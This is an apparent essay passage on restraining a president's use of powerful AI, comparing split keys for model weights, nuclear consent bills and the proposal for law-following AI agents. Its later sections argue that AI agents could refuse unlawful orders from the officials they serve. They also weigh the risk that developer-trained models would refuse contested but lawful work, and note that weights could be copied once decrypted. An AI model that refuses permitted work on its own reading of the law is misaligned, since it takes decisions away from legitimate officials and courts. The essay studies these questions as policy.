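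The AI counterpart is to encrypt a model's weights and divide the key among several people. MacAskill's plan for an international project would divide it among governments. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. Suppose the key is a number, and someone draws a sloping line that crosses the vertical axis at that number. Three people each receive a different point on the line. Any two of them can redraw the line and read off the key. One point alone reveals nothing, because a line can run from it to any number on the axis. To require *k* people, one replaces the line with a polynomial curve of degree *k* − 1, which takes *k* points to determine.

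Whether this constrains a president depends on who holds the points. If officials he can dismiss hold all of them, the arrangement works like the nuclear locks and stops only thieves and subordinates. If he holds one, an officer of Congress holds another and a court-appointed guardian holds the third, he needs one of the other two to agree.

A shared key is much better at preventing the first use of a model than at controlling what people do with it afterwards. A nuclear strike is a single act, but an agency may use a model all day for years. Once the holders combine their shares of the key, the weights sit unencrypted in the memory of the chips that run them, where the people operating the data centre might copy them. Special hardware can make copying harder. The holders would also be approving the whole model rather than each use of it, and an agency might use it to summarise meetings in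 the morning and search citizens' messages in the afternoon. If the holders refused, a president could use an open-weight model instead.

### Bills to require consent

According to Rudesill, Congress has voted only once on whether to set rules for the use of nuclear weapons. In April 1972 the Senate rejected an amendment by Senator William Fulbright by 68 votes to 10. The amendment would have barred the president from using nuclear weapons without Congress's explicit authorisation unless an enemy's nuclear weapons were already in the air or had exploded.

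Fulbright's amendment grew out of a bill that the Federation of American Scientists had drafted to let a committee of congressional leaders decide. In 2018 Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed that the defence secretary and the attorney general certify any launch order. The latest bill is the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, which Senator Edward Markey and six colleagues introduced in the Senate in January 2025.

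| Proposal | Who would have to agree | When the president could act alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fulbright | Congress | Enemy nuclear weapons are in the air or have exploded | Rejected |
| Federation of American Scientists | A committee of congressional leaders | Congress has declared war | Not enacted |
| Betts and Waxman | Defence secretary (order is genuine) and attorney general (order is legal) | Never | Not adopted |
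| Markey | Congress, by declaring war and expressly authorising the strike | Two senior defence officials confirm a nuclear strike on the country or an ally | No vote |

As of June 2026, the tracking site Congress Docket showed no action on Markey's bill since the Senate referred it to committee on the day he introduced it. He also drafted a Senate amendment to the 2026 defence bill with the same limit.

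Small differences in wording matter in these proposals. Fulbright's exception covered missiles in flight, while Markey's bill requires confirmation that "there has been a nuclear strike", which might stop a president from launching before the first enemy warhead lands. Some people would welcome that, but it would restrict retaliation as well as first use.

The Senate rejected Fulbright's amendment for several reasons. Some senators thought it infringed on the president's role as commander in chief. The amendment would also have weakened NATO's threat to use nuclear weapons first if the larger Soviet-led armies invaded Western Europe, and it covered conventional as well as nuclear forces. Rudesill therefore argues that the vote does not show that Congress lacks the power to make such rules.

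Legal scholars disagree about how far Congress can restrict a president's use of nuclear weapons. Robert Turner, in an essay that DiPippa summarises, held that Congress can't restrict a president's command at all and can only impeach him if he wrongly starts a war. Stephen Carter thought a president may use nuclear weapons to defend the country unless Congress forbids it, and that Congress may forbid it. DiPippa concludes that the Constitution requires Congress's approval for a pre-emptive strike, but that letting a special committee give that approval would take a constitutional amendment.

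Betts and Waxman avoid this problem by using an executive order, but a president could cancel the order in secret. Rudesill points out that Trump reportedly did something similar in his first term, when he used classified directives to remove much of the review that Obama had required before drone strikes and cyber operations. The president could also fire both officials in Betts and Waxman's plan at will.

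Rozenshtein proposes that Congress authorise high-capability AI systems before the executive branch deploys them. The usual objections to requiring congressional consent for nuclear use are that delay could invite a first strike and that the decision belongs to the president as commander-in-chief. Both are much weaker here. If Congress took three months to approve software that chooses whom the tax service investigates, the delay would not create a risk of attack, and the commander-in-chief argument barely applies to taxes. That argument would apply to an AI that selects military targets, but Congress could still approve the system in advance and leave its use in each battle to the president.

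Deciding what needs approval is harder. Agencies use AI for thousands of purposes, and suppliers update their models constantly, so Congress could not vote on each use or update. A law based on a model's test score would soon be out of date. Congress would do better to list the functions that need approval, such as monitoring Americans' communications or using force without a human decision. It could also borrow a method from Markey's bill, which forbids spending federal money on a first strike. A spending ban would be less effective for AI, because running a free model costs little, but agencies would still have to pay for staff and computers.

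Rozenshtein also doubts legislation because a president can veto limits on his own power, and if Congress overrides him, his officials can interpret the limits narrowly or classify the system. He suggests requiring human approval and an explanation for each critical decision, but he fears that the human would approve decisions without scrutinizing them. An officer who approves 500 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has less than a minute for each. Rozenshtein also proposes making government contractors accept audits, but national security agencies could exempt themselves. He says he is more confident in his diagnosis than in his remedies.

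### AI agents that refuse illegal orders

All these checks depend on people, and AI may reduce the number of people a president needs. In a 2025 Fordham Law Review article, Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter therefore propose building a check into the AI itself. They argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when those actions would benefit the people the agents work for, an approach they call law-following AI.

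*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) starts from the ordinary law on agents, meaning people who act on someone else's behalf. An employee who commits fraud on the boss's orders is still responsible for the fraud. The law assumes that agents have their own duty to obey it, which makes it harder for a boss to profit from crimes by delegating them. An AI agent that obeys every instruction would remove that obstacle.

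Officers must refuse illegal orders, but a nuclear warhead arms for anyone who has the code. An AI agent could, in principle, refuse an illegal order even if every human around it was willing to obey.

An AI agent's ability to refuse unlawful orders would be valuable in a clear case. For example, federal law forbids the president to ask the IRS to audit a particular person. If a White House aide told an AI agent to open audits of ten named journalists, the agent could decline and cite the statute.

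The law is less clear in most important disputes, and someone has to decide what it means. If the agent accepted the opinions of the president's lawyers, it would refuse low-level officials but obey the president whenever his lawyers approved, much as the coded locks on nuclear weapons restrain subordinates but not the president. Courts are the natural judges of disputed law, but they usually rule long after the event, and many secret programmes never reach them. If the agent relied on its own reading of the law, every copy might make the same mistake at once, including during a real emergency.

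Much would depend on the developer, whose training determines how the agent interprets a statute. Critics can fairly object that law-following AI transfers power from elected officials to companies. A developer that thought a surveillance programme unconstitutional could train its model to refuse to help with it, and thousands of federal offices would follow the company's opinion before any judge had considered the question. A model that refused only unlawful orders would nominally have met the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" from Anthropic, but the two sides would then have fought over who decides what is lawful.

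Limiting refusals to clear violations would answer much of this objection. Congress could publish a list of prohibitions, such as the one on audits, and require every supplier to train its models to follow them. In disputed cases, the agent could carry out the order but report it to an inspector general or a judge, or pause briefly if the harm would be irreversible. Developers would still influence how borderline cases are handled, but they would apply rules that legislators had written and outsiders could test. The law would also have to forbid agencies from using an open-weight model that had been trained not to refuse.

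Even an AI agent that always obeyed the law would not prevent everything that worries Rozenshtein. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that some actions are harmless when people do them but harmful when AI does them at great speed or scale. An official may legally read one person's public posts, and an agent might conclude that it may legally read everyone's. Many laws also depend on intent, which is hard to apply to software. Rozenshtein includes law-following AI among his proposals, but he says nobody has yet worked out how to teach a model what "following the law" means.

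### Whether Congress should legislate early

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act within a year of Hiroshima, and every later attempt to narrow the president's sole authority to use nuclear weapons has failed. Congress held no hearing on that authority between 1976 and 2017. This suggests that Congress should legislate on AI before presidents get used to controlling it.

A consent rule would probably have been easier to pass in 1946 than at any time since. No other country had the bomb then, so nobody could argue that the president needed to act within minutes or that consulting Congress would weaken deterrence. By 1972 opponents could make both arguments, and these helped to defeat Fulbright's proposal.

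But Congress legislated early and did not pass such a rule. DiPippa describes the Atomic Energy Act as a broad delegation of control to the president. That may overstate it, because the relevant clause arguably covers only custody of the weapons, and Truman had already claimed the decision to use them. But the Act made it easier for presidents to keep sole authority, because it let them decide when the armed forces got weapons and made most of the relevant facts secret. It also assigned nuclear matters to a single congressional committee, which gave other legislators less reason to learn about them.

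The Act entrenched the president's control mainly by setting no rule on the use of nuclear weapons. Congress was able to build on the rules the Act did set. It widened the Joint Committee's right to information in 1954 and eventually required authorisation for everything the Commission did.

Late legislation can also work. Rudesill notes that Congress left covert action and foreign intelligence surveillance almost entirely to presidents for decades, then wrote rules for both. The surveillance law came in 1978, after investigators exposed widespread spying on Americans. Nuclear command never produced a comparable scandal, because no president since Truman has used the bomb. AI is more like surveillance in this respect, since agencies use it every day and some of its abuses will probably come to light.

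Waiting for a scandal has drawbacks, though. People get hurt first, and a president could cite years of unchallenged practice in court. Agencies may also have dismissed the staff who used to do the work, which would make a ban expensive to obey. The content of an early law matters more than its date. A law that required agencies to adopt AI safely but left the details to the president would repeat the omission of 1946. A short law could do better by listing a few things that no agency may do with AI without Congress's approval. Congress should put an expiry date on each permission but not on the prohibitions, because otherwise a president who disliked a prohibition could let it lapse and veto its renewal.
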